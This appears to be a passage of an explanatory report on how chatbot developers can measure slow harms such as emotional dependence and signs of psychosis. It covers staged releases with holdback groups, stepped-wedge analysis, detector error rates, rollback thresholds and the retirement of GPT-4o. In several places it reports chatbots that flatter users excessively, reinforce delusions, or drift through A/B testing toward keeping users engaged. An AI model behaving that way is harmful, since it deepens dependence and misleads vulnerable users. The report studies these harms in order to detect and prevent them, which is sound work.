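According to the guideline, most side effects first appear, and are most frequent, in the first few months. Treating several hundred people for six months should be enough to show whether the more common effects grow or fade, and to reveal delayed ones that affect roughly 0.5% to 5% of patients. Because some serious effects might take longer than six months to appear, ICH also asks for 100 people to be treated for a year. ICH says this number is largely a judgement, based on the chance of detecting a harm and on what is practical. It does not expect companies to characterise harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000 before approval.

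ICH asks for more people or more time when there is reason to expect a late or worsening harm, for example because a related drug caused one. It also suggests larger studies when the benefit is small, when healthy people will take the drug, or when the drug might add to an illness that is already common in the patients. Several of these exceptions would apply to chatbots. Most users are healthy, for instance, and loneliness and depression are already common.

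Companies do not always meet the standard. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, examined medicines approved in the European Union between 2011 and 2023. Of 154 medicines for long-term use, excluding those for rare diseases, they counted 83 (54%) as meeting the six-month recommendation. The true number is probably higher, because 57 of the other 71 lacked usable figures and only 14 had clearly been tested for six months on too few people.

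### A harm that took years to find

Doctors prescribe bisphosphonates to strengthen thinning bones. Some women who took them for years broke a thigh bone in an unusual way, with little or no force. The drugs' approval trials lasted three or four years, and according to *Controversies in the treatment of postmenopausal osteoporosis*, the first reports of these fractures came only after people had used the drugs for longer than that.

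Lo, Neugebauer and colleagues used the health records of 87,820 women who had started taking bisphosphonates (*Risk of complete atypical femur fracture with Oral bisphosphonate exposure beyond three years*, 2020). They adjusted for differences, such as bone density and earlier fractures, between women who stopped within three years and women who continued.

| Time since starting | Fractures per 100,000 women who stopped within three years | Fractures per 100,000 women who continued |
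|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 27 | 120 |
| 10 years | 27 | 363 |

These estimates are imprecise because they are based on only 46 confirmed fractures. The 95% confidence interval for the last figure is 132 to 593. Women who continued may also have differed in ways the records did not show.

An earlier analysis had combined three randomised trials with 14,195 participants and found no link between the drugs and fractures of this part of the thigh bone. But only 3,600 participants had taken the drugs for more than three years. At the rate Lo and colleagues later estimated, a group that size would have had about four of the unusual fractures by the fifth year. The researchers could easily have missed those, because in most cases nobody had examined the X-rays. By the formula above, detecting the five-year difference would require about 13,000 women in each group. Lo and colleagues consider a randomised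 trial of this harm impossible because of the size and time required.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

A drug company may need years to recruit a few thousand patients, but the maker of a popular chatbot could give a new version to 400,000 people in a day. The hard part for the chatbot maker is waiting for the later weeks of the release and finding out how users are doing.

The number of people exposed also affects how large a gap in the evidence is acceptable. A harm that affects one person in 1,000 is about the rarest that ICH expects a company to study before approval. Among 500 million chatbot users, it would affect half a million people. ICH's figure of 1,500 people would therefore be a poor standard for a product used on this scale.

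Unlike participants in a drug trial, who receive a known dose of a fixed substance, chatbot users choose how much to use the product, from one question a week to six hours a night, and each of them gets different replies. Unless the developer reports results for the heaviest users separately, readers can learn little about them from an average over all users. There is no placebo, so in practice the developer compares the new version with an older one, which may itself be harmful. Participants can also use a rival's chatbot whenever they like.

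A chatbot may change several times in a year, whereas a bisphosphonate tablet is the same after ten years. OpenAI had updated GPT-5 by October 2025, less than three months after releasing it. A developer that followed 100 users for a year would often end up with evidence about a model it had since withdrawn.

That evidence could still help in planning the next study. If a model caused late harm, a developer could study its successor for longer, following ICH's approach to related drugs.

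## Designing a staged release that produces evidence

Releasing a model gradually does not by itself produce evidence about slow harms. Suppose a developer gives a new version to 1% of users, watches for crashes and complaints, and expands to 10% a few days later. This limits how many people an obvious fault affects. But if the new version makes people lonelier after nine weeks, everyone will have it before the harm begins, and nobody will still be using the old version for comparison.

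In an early staged release in 2019, OpenAI published four increasingly large versions of its language model GPT-2 over nine months because it was worried about misuse. Anyone could download each version, so the stages limited how capable the public model was but not who could use it.

In January 2026, OpenAI gave a limited test group a ChatGPT feature that draws on medical records, and it later offered the feature to all eligible adults in the United States, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI*. A test group can reveal faults such as misread laboratory results. To learn whether the feature leaves people healthier or more anxious, a developer also has to follow similar people who don't have it.

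### Decisions to make before the first stage

Suppose a developer has built a warmer version of its chatbot and suspects that the new version could increase emotional dependence. The developer should first choose one main outcome, such as the total score on a questionnaire about failed attempts to cut down on chatbot use, lost sleep and cancelled plans. If the developer promises only to "monitor wellbeing", it can later pick whichever answers look best.

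It should then randomly choose some accounts to receive the new version and others to keep the old one as a holdback group. Each account has to stay on its assigned version for the whole stage. A holdback group can correct a misleading early result. Sigerson and colleagues recount that when YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but after three months they were watching more than the holdback group.

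Both groups should get the same survey before the stage begins and then at fixed points, perhaps after four, eight and 12 weeks. The stage should last at least as long as the suspected harm might take to appear. If dependence might take nine weeks, the last user to join needs at least nine weeks with the new version, and a survey at week 12 leaves some margin. If nobody knows how long the harm takes to appear, the developer can expand the release after 12 weeks but keep following a smaller random group.

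Finally, the developer should write down which results would stop the expansion. It is better to base this rule on the confidence interval for the difference between the groups than to continue whenever the difference isn't significant, because a study that is too small will usually find no significant difference. In this invented example, the developer has decided that a rise of 0.2 standard deviations in dependence would be unacceptable.

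| 95% confidence interval for the rise in dependence | Decision |
|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.33 | go back to the old version |
| −0.04 to 0.24 | stay at this stage and survey more users |
| −0.12 to 0.16 | expand |

With about 400 people answering in each group, the developer would have an 80% chance of being allowed to expand the release if the two versions were equally safe. A much larger study might produce an interval of 0.02 to 0.10, which would show a small but real rise. The developer should also decide in advance whether it would accept such a rise.

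OpenAI's experience shows why a company should set its decision rule before it sees the results. After its 2025 study with MIT linked heavy use to worse outcomes, safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. According to three employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed for months. If the researchers and the product team had agreed beforehand on how large a study they needed and how they would respond to a bad result, they would have settled that argument before the results came in.

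### Choosing at random when each user switches

If the developer expects to give nearly everyone the new version eventually, it can randomise when they get it. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial* (Campbell, Hemming and Taljaard, 2019) describes the basic design, in which every group starts without the treatment, the groups switch to it in a random order, and none switches back. Medical trials usually randomise whole clinics or villages, but a chatbot developer can randomise individual accounts.

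The schedule below adds a holdback group to the usual design.

| Group | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 | Weeks 13–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | old | new, first 4 weeks of use | new, weeks 5–8 of use | new, weeks 9–12 of use |
| B | old | old | new, first 4 weeks of use | new, weeks 5–8 of use |
| C | old | old | old | new, first 4 weeks of use |
| Holdback | old | old | old | old |

Comparing group A with the holdback group during the same weeks keeps a seasonal change, such as increased loneliness at Christmas, from being mistaken for an effect of the new version. The usual design has no holdback group, so by group A's ninth week with the new version, nobody would still have the old one.

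The analysis also has to allow for harms that build up. The standard method assumes that a treatment has its full effect immediately. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, proved that when the effect grows with time, this method can report the opposite of the truth. For groups A, B and C without the holdback, and assuming a correlation of 0.5 between each person's scores in different periods, their formula gives:

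estimated effect = 1.07E₁ + 0.14E₂ − 0.21E₃

Here E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the true effects in a user's first, second and third four-week periods with the new version. Suppose the version has no effect on dependence for eight weeks and then raises it by 10 points. The estimate is −2.1, so the developer would conclude that the harmful version slightly reduced dependence. To avoid this, the analyst can estimate a separate effect for each period of use. The simple comparison of group A with the holdback group in the last four weeks would also show the 10-point rise.

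An effect can depend on the date as well as on how long someone has used the product, for example if the developer rewrites the new version's system prompt in week 10. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2024) found in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* that an analysis that allows for only one of these can get the sign of the effect wrong when the effect also depends on the other. The developer should therefore leave both versions unchanged during the study if it can, and record the date of any change it has to make.

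The groups don't have to be the same size. *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* studied releases in which nobody can switch back and effects carry over into later periods. According to *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023), a survey of such methods, the estimate is most precise when a study switches few users at first, then more, then fewer again. A small first group also suits a developer worried about harm, but these group sizes are calculated to maximise precision, without accounting for safety.

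Researchers at the University of Wisconsin used this kind of release for AI software that listens to medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) describes how they randomly assigned 66 clinicians to three waves over 24 weeks, with a wellbeing questionnaire as the main outcome. Before the trial, a separate group of 20 clinicians used the software for over three months. In that time, a change to the note template cut the accuracy of diagnosis codes from 79% to 35%, and the team fixed the problem before the trial began. The trial found less exhaustion among clinicians using the software but no significant gain in professional fulfilment, according to Consultant360, a website for clinicians.

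Long stepped-wedge trials lose participants like any other long study. Campbell and colleagues describe a trial of an exercise programme for 171 dialysis patients, whose clinics started the programme after 12, 24 or 36 weeks. Only 113 patients completed all five measurements over 48 weeks.

### Volunteers and missing users

Volunteers, such as those in the "alpha" phase that OpenAI proposed after April 2025, are likely to be more enthusiastic and more experienced than later users. Randomly assigning volunteers to the old and new versions makes the comparison fair, but the results may not apply to other users. The developer can check by comparing volunteers' ages, hours of use and initial survey scores with those of a random sample of all users.

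Short stages have a similar problem even when the participants aren't volunteers. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments include too many highly active users. Someone who opens a chatbot every day is certain to appear in a one-week test, while someone who opens it on one random day a month has about a one in four chance. Including more heavy users may help the developer find dependence, but the developer will then overestimate how common it is among all users.

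A developer may exclude people with mental illness from the early stages of a release to protect them. *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (Garcia, Chua and Brah, 2025) explains why results from other users may not apply to them. If someone writes that a drug cartel is after him, advice to hide or call the police suits a person in real danger but could feed another person's paranoia. About 23% of Americans had some form of mental illness in 2022, according to a figure the paper cites, so excluding all of them would leave a large gap in the evidence and protect them only until full release.

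Garcia and colleagues propose a gradual alternative for chatbots used in psychiatry. A clinic would start with closely supervised patients who have mild depression or anxiety, then test the chatbot separately in related groups. Success with mild anxiety would not justify using it with people who have psychosis. The clinic would also reassess the chatbot after any substantial update and could withdraw it from a group that it harmed. A general chatbot is already available to people with psychosis, so its developer cannot control access in this way. The developer could still invite a small group of these users to try a new version with clinical support before releasing it to everyone.

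### Novelty, switching and misleading measures

People often react differently to a product in the first few days than they do later. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, distinguish novelty effects, in which initial interest fades, from primacy effects, in which people use a feature more as they get used to it. In one experiment, Microsoft changed a button on its news page to open the Mail app instead of Outlook.com. Clicks rose by 28%, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers believe people were clicking because the button no longer did what they expected. Microsoft stopped the experiment early to avoid annoying users.

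Staggered groups let the developer measure how the effect changes with longer use. In weeks 9 to 12, groups A and B both have the new version, but group A has had it for four weeks longer. Because users are assigned to the groups at random and the dates are the same, a difference between their scores is due to the extra time. If group A likes the new version less but is more dependent on it, the developer has found the pattern that Kirk and colleagues saw with warm chatbots. Plotting the effect against the number of days each person has used the new version is less reliable, because only the most loyal users reach the highest numbers of days and the trend may therefore reflect who is left.

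*Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) also recommends splitting the users of a new version into two groups to measure novelty. In most of the cases it describes, the experimenters hadn't expected a novelty effect. It warns that launching an experiment on a weekend can produce a trend that resembles a novelty effect.

Users who switch versions make the groups more alike. Suppose 20% of the group assigned to the new version find a way back to the old one, and 10% of the holdback group get the new one through a second account. Then 80% of the first group and 10% of the second use the new version, a difference of 70 percentage points instead of 100. If the version affects everyone equally, the developer will see only 70% of its effect and will need about twice as many users to detect it (1/0.7² ≈ 2.04). Dropping everyone who switched would be worse, because people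 may switch when a version upsets them. The developer should analyse users by their original assignment and report how many switched.

A developer running a staged release cannot see in its own logs when people move to a rival's chatbot. Zhao and colleagues could block other AI websites because participants had agreed to it, but the developer would have to ask about other chatbots in its surveys.

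A well-randomised release can also fail if it measures only ratings and return visits. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares this kind of testing to a step of training. If a developer tries many changes and keeps only those that bring people back, its chatbot will gradually get better at retaining users, even if nobody trained it to do so. Harm can also either raise or lower return visits, since a dependent user comes back more often and someone in hospital with psychosis stops using the chatbot. More use can even mean that a product is broken. Sadeghi and colleagues mention a Microsoft experiment in which a bug produced a blank page, and page views soared because people kept refreshing it.

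### Predicting later effects from early ones

Some researchers try to estimate long-term effects without waiting for them. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into a prediction of the later outcome. In an invented example, a developer has followed earlier users for six months. Each extra point of craving in week three went with 0.5 more points of dependence at six months, and each hour of lost sleep went with 2 more points. A three-week experiment then finds that the new version raises craving by 1 point and reduces sleep by 0.2 hours. The predicted effect on dependence is:

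0.5 × 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.9 points

The calculation depends on three assumptions. First, the experiment has to give a fair estimate of the early effects, which random assignment provides. Second, the version's whole effect on dependence has to pass through craving and sleep. The calculation would therefore miss a chatbot that made people dependent by replacing their friends without affecting craving or sleep. Third, the early measures have to predict dependence among the new users as they did among the earlier ones.

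Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three others. Measures from the first 18 months were enough to give a good estimate of the effect on employment over nine years.

Unlike a training course, a chatbot is something people keep using. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran, Bibaut and Kallus, 2023) shows that when exposure continues, the surrogate method estimates only the effect of a treatment that ends when researchers take the early measurements. In a three-week chatbot study, the method would in effect predict what happens to people who use the new version for three weeks and then go back to the old one.

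Their alternative is to learn how users change from one period to the next under each version and project those changes forward. For example, suppose that each week 1% of users who are not yet dependent become dependent under the new version, compared with 0.5% under the old one, and that nobody recovers. A four-week experiment would find dependence rates of about 3.9% and 2.0%, and the projected rates after 12 weeks would be 11.4% and 5.8%. This works only if the developer measures everything about users that affects what happens next, and if the same pattern continues. If dependence never begins before week nine and has no measurable early signs, the experiment will find no difference between the versions, and the projected rates will both be zero.

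*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also presents a method for estimating the effects of lasting product changes. The method outperformed existing ones in two experiments on the social network WeChat, each with more than a million users.

Companies with many completed long experiments can learn from those instead. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, used 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to predict a change's effect on day 55 from its first 20 days. Their data suggested that the second and third assumptions of the surrogate index did not hold. Their method bases its prediction on the later results of past experiments that had similar early effects. This improved accuracy, but it still assumes that the new experiment resembles some of the old ones.

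A chatbot developer would need a similar collection for wellbeing, and even a large one might be a poor guide to harm. Sigerson and colleagues point out that companies tend to stop obviously bad experiments early, so they have less evidence on how bad effects develop. A developer can reasonably use these methods to decide which versions to study for longer, but it would be risky to skip the longer study because of them.

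### Consent and the harm of switching

Companies routinely change their products for random groups of users without asking. If a developer is going to release a model gradually anyway, choosing the first users at random exposes no more people to it. But the developer should ask for consent before studying these users' wellbeing, because it would be asking about private matters and may want to link the answers to conversations. It should ask before assigning versions, since users who have already grown fond of a warm chatbot might be more willing to take part.

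The developer can tell people that they may receive one of two versions without saying which. Someone also has to be ready to help if a survey answer suggests that a user is in danger. In the Wisconsin trial, clinicians consented to the research and patients gave consent for the software during their appointments. The study qualified for a quicker ethics review as minimal-risk research because the hospital had bought the software for clinical use regardless of the trial.

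The developer should be able to stop a staged release, because eventual access for everyone is no ethical advantage when the chatbot is suspected of harm. Some researchers defend stepped-wedge trials on the grounds that everyone eventually gets the treatment. Campbell and colleagues note the objection that this assumes the treatment is beneficial, in which case it is unclear why anyone needs a trial. To protect the holdback group as well, a developer that finds a better way to respond to suicidal users should add it to both versions, even though the study then can't measure the effect of that improvement.

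Changing someone's chatbot can itself cause distress. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some users of AI companions grieved when an update changed their companion's personality. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who tried to recreate a model they were about to lose. A developer should therefore give attached users notice before switching them and avoid moving them back and forth between versions.

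This also complicates the results, because the woman in the new city might score worse in her first week with a new version simply because she misses the old one. Including people who have never used either version would help, since they have nothing to miss. If the new version is harmful in itself, newcomers assigned to it should also get worse over time compared with newcomers assigned to the old one.

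### When the model changes before the study ends

Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At that pace, about five more would appear during a 12-week study. Even if only some of them replaced a model already in use, the study's results would often arrive after most people had switched to a newer model.

The developer can keep a small random group on the same model until the study ends. This gives a clear answer about that model, but those users have to wait for improvements. Alternatively, the developer can give one group every update while a holdback group keeps the original model. Sigerson and colleagues describe these cumulative holdbacks and the difficulty of interpreting them. If dependence is higher in the updated group after a year, the developer knows that the updates together raised it, but not which one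 was responsible or whether the latest model is still harmful.

Developers can also reply that they don't need to start again with every model, because the effects depend on features such as warmth, memory or voice. Kirk and colleagues' scale of warmth somewhat supports this, because a developer could measure where a new model falls on it and look up the likely effect on attachment. But their warmer settings were also more sycophantic, so an equally warm but less sycophantic model might have a different effect.

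A feature can also have opposite effects in different models. Memory made things worse for the man with the receipts because his chatbot kept returning to "your signals". A more sceptical model with the same memory could remind him that he had felt better after a night's sleep. Results about voice are less likely to carry over to other models, because the initial finding that voice was better than text does not appear in the later account of Fang and colleagues' trial.

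Athey and colleagues suggest building a "library" of early measures that have correctly predicted later outcomes in several studies. Developers could do the same for features. Suppose that making a chatbot warmer raised dependence by 5, 6 and 7 points in randomised studies of three different models. If m is the average effect, s is its standard deviation across the three models, and the effects vary from model to model in a bell-shaped pattern, a 95% prediction interval for the next model is:

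m ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3)

This gives a range of about 1 to 11 points. If the three effects were 0, 6 and 12, the average would still be 6, but the range would be about −24 to 36, which is too wide to be useful. Three results can therefore support a rough prediction if they are consistent, but one result doesn't show how much the effect varies.

A developer would have a reasonable case for carrying evidence over if:

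- several randomised studies had changed the feature while leaving the rest of the model alone;
- the results were similar across models that differed in other ways;
- the new model's warmth, or other feature, was within the range those studies covered;
- a short experiment with the new model found the early effects that the older studies would predict.

The last of these conditions requires a new trial, but it could last perhaps three weeks instead of 12. The experts consulted by Sigerson and colleagues agreed that early measures predict well only among experiments of the same kind, so a change to a model's memory of its users would need its own long study. Even if all four conditions were met, the evidence would cover only the feature in question, and a new model might cause a harm that none of the older ones did.

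### What each stage can establish

The plan below is for a major change to a chatbot's manner or memory. The middle two stages can run at the same time, so full release could come after about 26 weeks. That would be too long for a minor update, and a developer might shorten it if earlier evidence still applied. The numbers of users come from the sample-size formulas, on the assumption that the developer can detect nearly every case and that most users stay.

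| Stage | Users | Weeks | Claims it can support | Claims it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and volunteers | 500 | 2 | readers of the transcripts found no obvious flattery or other glaring faults | ordinary users will be safe; no harm begins after week two |
| Random trial with a holdback group | 400 completing surveys in each group | 12 | average dependence did not rise by 0.2 standard deviations or more | rare harms did not increase; no small group got much worse |
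| Trial with clinical support for people at higher risk | 400 completing surveys in each group | 12 | average sleep or distress in this group did not worsen by 0.2 standard deviations or more | the version does not trigger psychosis; the result applies to people too ill to take part |
| Wider random release | 40,000 in each group | 12 | a harm that affects 0.08% of users within 12 weeks did not double | the harm did not rise by a quarter; nothing begins after week 12 |
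| Full release with a cumulative holdback group | 50,000 followed in each group | 52 | the year's updates together did not raise average dependence by 0.2 standard deviations or more | a particular update was safe; the newest model is safe over a year |

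## Monitoring after full release and deciding when to roll back

Once everyone has a new model, its developer can count harms that are far too rare to measure well in a trial. At the rate OpenAI estimated in October 2025, a trial with 40,000 people would include about 28 with possible signs of psychosis or mania in one week, while ChatGPT had over half a million. But by then nearly all users have the same version, so there are few people to compare them with, and some users have grown so attached to it that losing it could hurt them.

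### Counting rare signs in live traffic

A developer first defines what it is looking for, such as signs of mania, in enough detail that different people would classify the same conversation the same way. Software then applies the definitions to messages. Clinicians check a sample of the results, and analysts correct the totals using the errors the clinicians find. The analysts then divide the number of people who showed a sign in a given week by the number who used the product that week.

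OpenAI had outside mental health experts review its definitions before it published its estimates on 27 October 2025. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the shares of users into numbers of people, using a figure of 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
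| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding the headcounts would count them more than once. OpenAI called the figures its best current estimates and warned that they might change significantly as its definitions, methods and users changed. The estimates include everyone who showed a sign, whatever the cause. Platformer notes that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, and many of them would have had such thoughts without a chatbot.

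A fair comparison between developers needs figures that use the same unit, the same period and similar definitions. For example, 0.01% of messages would seem a much smaller problem than 0.07% of users, but both figures here describe ChatGPT.

In February 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, but it gave no new estimates of how many showed these signs. If the October rate still held, 630,000 out of 900 million users would have shown signs of possible psychosis or mania. New estimates would be needed to check whether the rate had changed.

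OpenAI also reported that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether the chatbot's replies were desirable. That range does not measure how reliably they would recognise mania in a user's messages. It also includes agreement by chance, since two people who each approved half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Take again the million users of whom 700, or 0.07%, have signs of psychosis or mania, but with a better detector that catches 95% of them, or 665, instead of 80%. It still wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or 999 people, so the share of flags that are right is:

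665 / (665 + 999) ≈ 40%

The detector is wrong about most of the people it flags because people without signs outnumber those with them by more than 1,400 to one. A developer that simply counted flags would report a rate of 0.166%, more than twice the true one. If it knows the share of true cases the detector catches, s, and the share of other people it wrongly flags, f, it can correct the figure:

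true rate = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

This gives 0.07% again, but the result is very sensitive to f. If the detector flagged 0.12% of other people but the developer still assumed 0.1%, the estimate would be 0.091%, a false rise of 30%.

Clinicians would need to review only 400 flagged people to estimate the share of correct flags to within about five percentage points. Finding the cases the detector missed is much harder, because there are only 35 among the 998,336 people it did not flag. Clinicians who reviewed 10,000 of those people would probably find no missed cases, and by the rule of three there could still be about 300 in the whole group. OpenAI did not publish false-alarm or missed-case rates with its estimates.

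False alarms also create work if a person has to read each flagged conversation. Among 800 million users, this detector would flag about 1.3 million people a week. Spending five minutes on each person's conversations would take about 2,800 full-time staff. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the tiny group reviewing ChatGPT messages could not keep up with the disturbing content.

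### What a weekly rate hides

A weekly rate cannot show whether the same people are flagged every week. If new cases appear at a steady pace, the number of people with signs in a given week is roughly:

weekly cases = new cases per week × average length in weeks

The 700 people in the example could be 70 new cases a week that last ten weeks each, or 350 new cases a week that last two weeks each. A new model that made episodes half as common but twice as long would leave the weekly rate unchanged. The rate also doesn't show whether someone is getting worse. The man with the receipts counts once in week two, when he sends a single odd message, and once in week six, when he sends hundreds.

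If the developer linked each person's data from week to week, it could see when the signs began, how long they lasted and whether they took up a growing share of the conversation. It could also see whether people got worse after an update, although it would still need a comparison group to show that the update was responsible.

OpenAI tried a version of this in its early research with MIT. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran 25 automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations. Five broad classifiers checked for themes such as loneliness or dependence. When one of these detected its theme, narrower classifiers checked for details, such as the chatbot calling the user by a pet name.

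The researchers compared a random sample of ChatGPT voice mode users with heavy users, who had ranked in the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. They then tracked about 6,000 heavy users over three months. Most of them showed any given sign rarely or never. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would have hidden this group.

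For each heavy user with at least 14 days of activity, Phang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that showed a sign. Most lines were flat or sloped down, but a small number sloped up. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in those users' lives had caused the rise. The downward slopes may partly be regression to the mean, because everyone entered the heavy-user group on a day of unusually heavy use.

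They also had 4,076 survey responses and could compare about 400 people's answers with their conversations. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger the classifiers more often. This is evidence that the classifiers detected something users recognised, although people chose whether to answer the survey.

To protect privacy, Phang and colleagues let only software read the conversations and kept the labels without the text, so nobody could check a doubtful label against what the person had written. Labels linked to the same person over time are sensitive even without the text, since ten flagged weeks in a row amount to a psychiatric history that could seriously harm that person if it leaked.

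A developer could reduce the risk by linking records only for a random sample of people who agree to it, and deleting the links after a fixed period. If 100,000 people agreed, about 70 would have signs of psychosis or mania in a typical week. That might be enough people to learn how episodes usually develop, but it would be far too few to compare two versions of a model. The sample would also miss some of the people who matter most, because people who believe they are being watched will probably refuse.

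### Fewer bad replies, or fewer people harmed

OpenAI also said in its October 2025 announcement that an update to GPT-5 had greatly reduced bad replies, meaning those that did not fully meet the company's standards. The table shows the reduction by each of OpenAI's three measures. The middle column was calculated from the published test scores.

| Subject | Live traffic, estimated | Difficult automated tests | Clinicians' ratings of difficult conversations |
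|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

The first two columns compare the update with the August version of GPT-5, and the last compares it with GPT-4o, so the columns need not match. All three point to a real improvement in the replies.

However, a 65% fall in bad replies does not mean that 65% fewer people were harmed, because harm may not be proportional to bad replies. The woman in the new city might never have received a bad reply, so a model that gave none could still leave her crying during an outage.

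Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish new prevalence figures within six months to a year, to show whether its changes had reduced the harms it was tracking. Such figures would help, but they can mislead. If a chatbot gets better at talking to suicidal people, more of them may confide in it, and the measured rate will rise even though fewer come to harm. If it annoys them so much that they switch to a rival's, the rate will fall without anyone being better off. The developer would still need to survey users and a holdback group.

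### Setting thresholds for action

In a product this large, a change can be statistically significant and still be a poor reason to act. If 560,000 people show a sign each week, chance alone would typically move the count by only about 750, so even a rise of 0.5% would be significant. Exam season or a small adjustment to the detector could easily cause a larger change. As in a staged release, the developer therefore needs to set a limit beforehand and keep a holdback group to measure against.

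These invented thresholds show what a developer might agree before release:

| Finding, compared with the holdback group | Agreed action |
|---|---|
| Clinicians find twice as many bad replies in sensitive conversations | apply a partial fix within two days |
| Signs of psychosis or mania are 10% more common two weeks running | stop giving the version to new users while clinicians check a sample |
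| The clinicians' check confirms a rise of at least 25% | return to the old version |
| Average dependence is at least 0.2 standard deviations higher after 12 weeks | replace the version gradually, with notice |

Even with perfect detection, the developer would need about 2.4 million people in each group for an 80% chance of finding a 10% rise in a rate of 0.07%. Most trials could not be that large, but each group would be only 0.3% of 800 million users.

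A partial fix changes how the chatbot behaves without replacing the whole model. In 2025 OpenAI began sending sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take a break during long sessions. Such fixes are fast and easy to reverse, and they leave the rest of the product unchanged. The developer should still give each fix to a random group of users first, to learn which ones help.

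Partial fixes can also upset people. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Some users complained that the switches interrupted established conversations and took them away from the model they preferred for emotional ones.

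A full rollback works even if the developer does not know what made the new version harmful. It is a good choice only if the old version was safer. That was doubtful in April 2025, because the version OpenAI restored may also have been too flattering. A rollback also gets harder with time, because people become attached to the harmful version during the weeks it takes the developer to detect a slow harm.

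### The removal and return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, by Wu's count, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI removed access to GPT-4o at the same time, but restored it after users protested.

The company already had some evidence that changing the chatbot could upset users. In Phang and colleagues' November 2024 survey, both ordinary and heavy users seemed sensitive to changes in the chatbot's voice or personality, and heavy users reported slightly more distress.

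People protested the loss of GPT-4o for different reasons. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep the model and found signs of personal attachment in 402 of them (27%). Other users had built their work around it, and one called losing it without notice a huge blow to business. A company that treated all complaints as evidence of emotional dependence would therefore overestimate the problem.

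The second time OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it gave 15 days' notice (OpenAI, 2026). It announced on 29 January that the model would be retired on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models now offered more warmth and more control over their style. It said it had brought GPT-4o back after the first retirement partly because some paying users needed more time to move their work. The announcement did not present the second retirement as a safety measure or report how the remaining users were doing.

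Fortune (2026) calculated that 0.1% of daily users could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. More than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week, so the true number may have been several times higher. A tiny percentage can also include many of the most attached users, because people who did not care which model they used had little reason to keep choosing an old one.

Some users who left GPT-4o soon had to switch models again. OpenAI had said that feedback about GPT-4o shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but it retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Someone who switched to GPT-5.1 on the day OpenAI retired GPT-4o would have had it for less than four weeks.

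### How people react when a companion changes

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied two updates that changed how a chatbot behaved. In the first, in February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. The second was the switch to GPT-5. Boles reports that the researchers analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change.

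| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Users described their chatbot as "gone" or as "someone else". The increase in negative posts about Replika lasted close to a month, according to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*

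These figures describe posts, and De Freitas cautions that Reddit users are not typical and that words are not a diagnosis. The negative share may also have risen because unhappy people posted more. If the people behind the 13% of posts that were negative had each posted four times as often, and everyone else had posted as before, that share would have risen to 37%.

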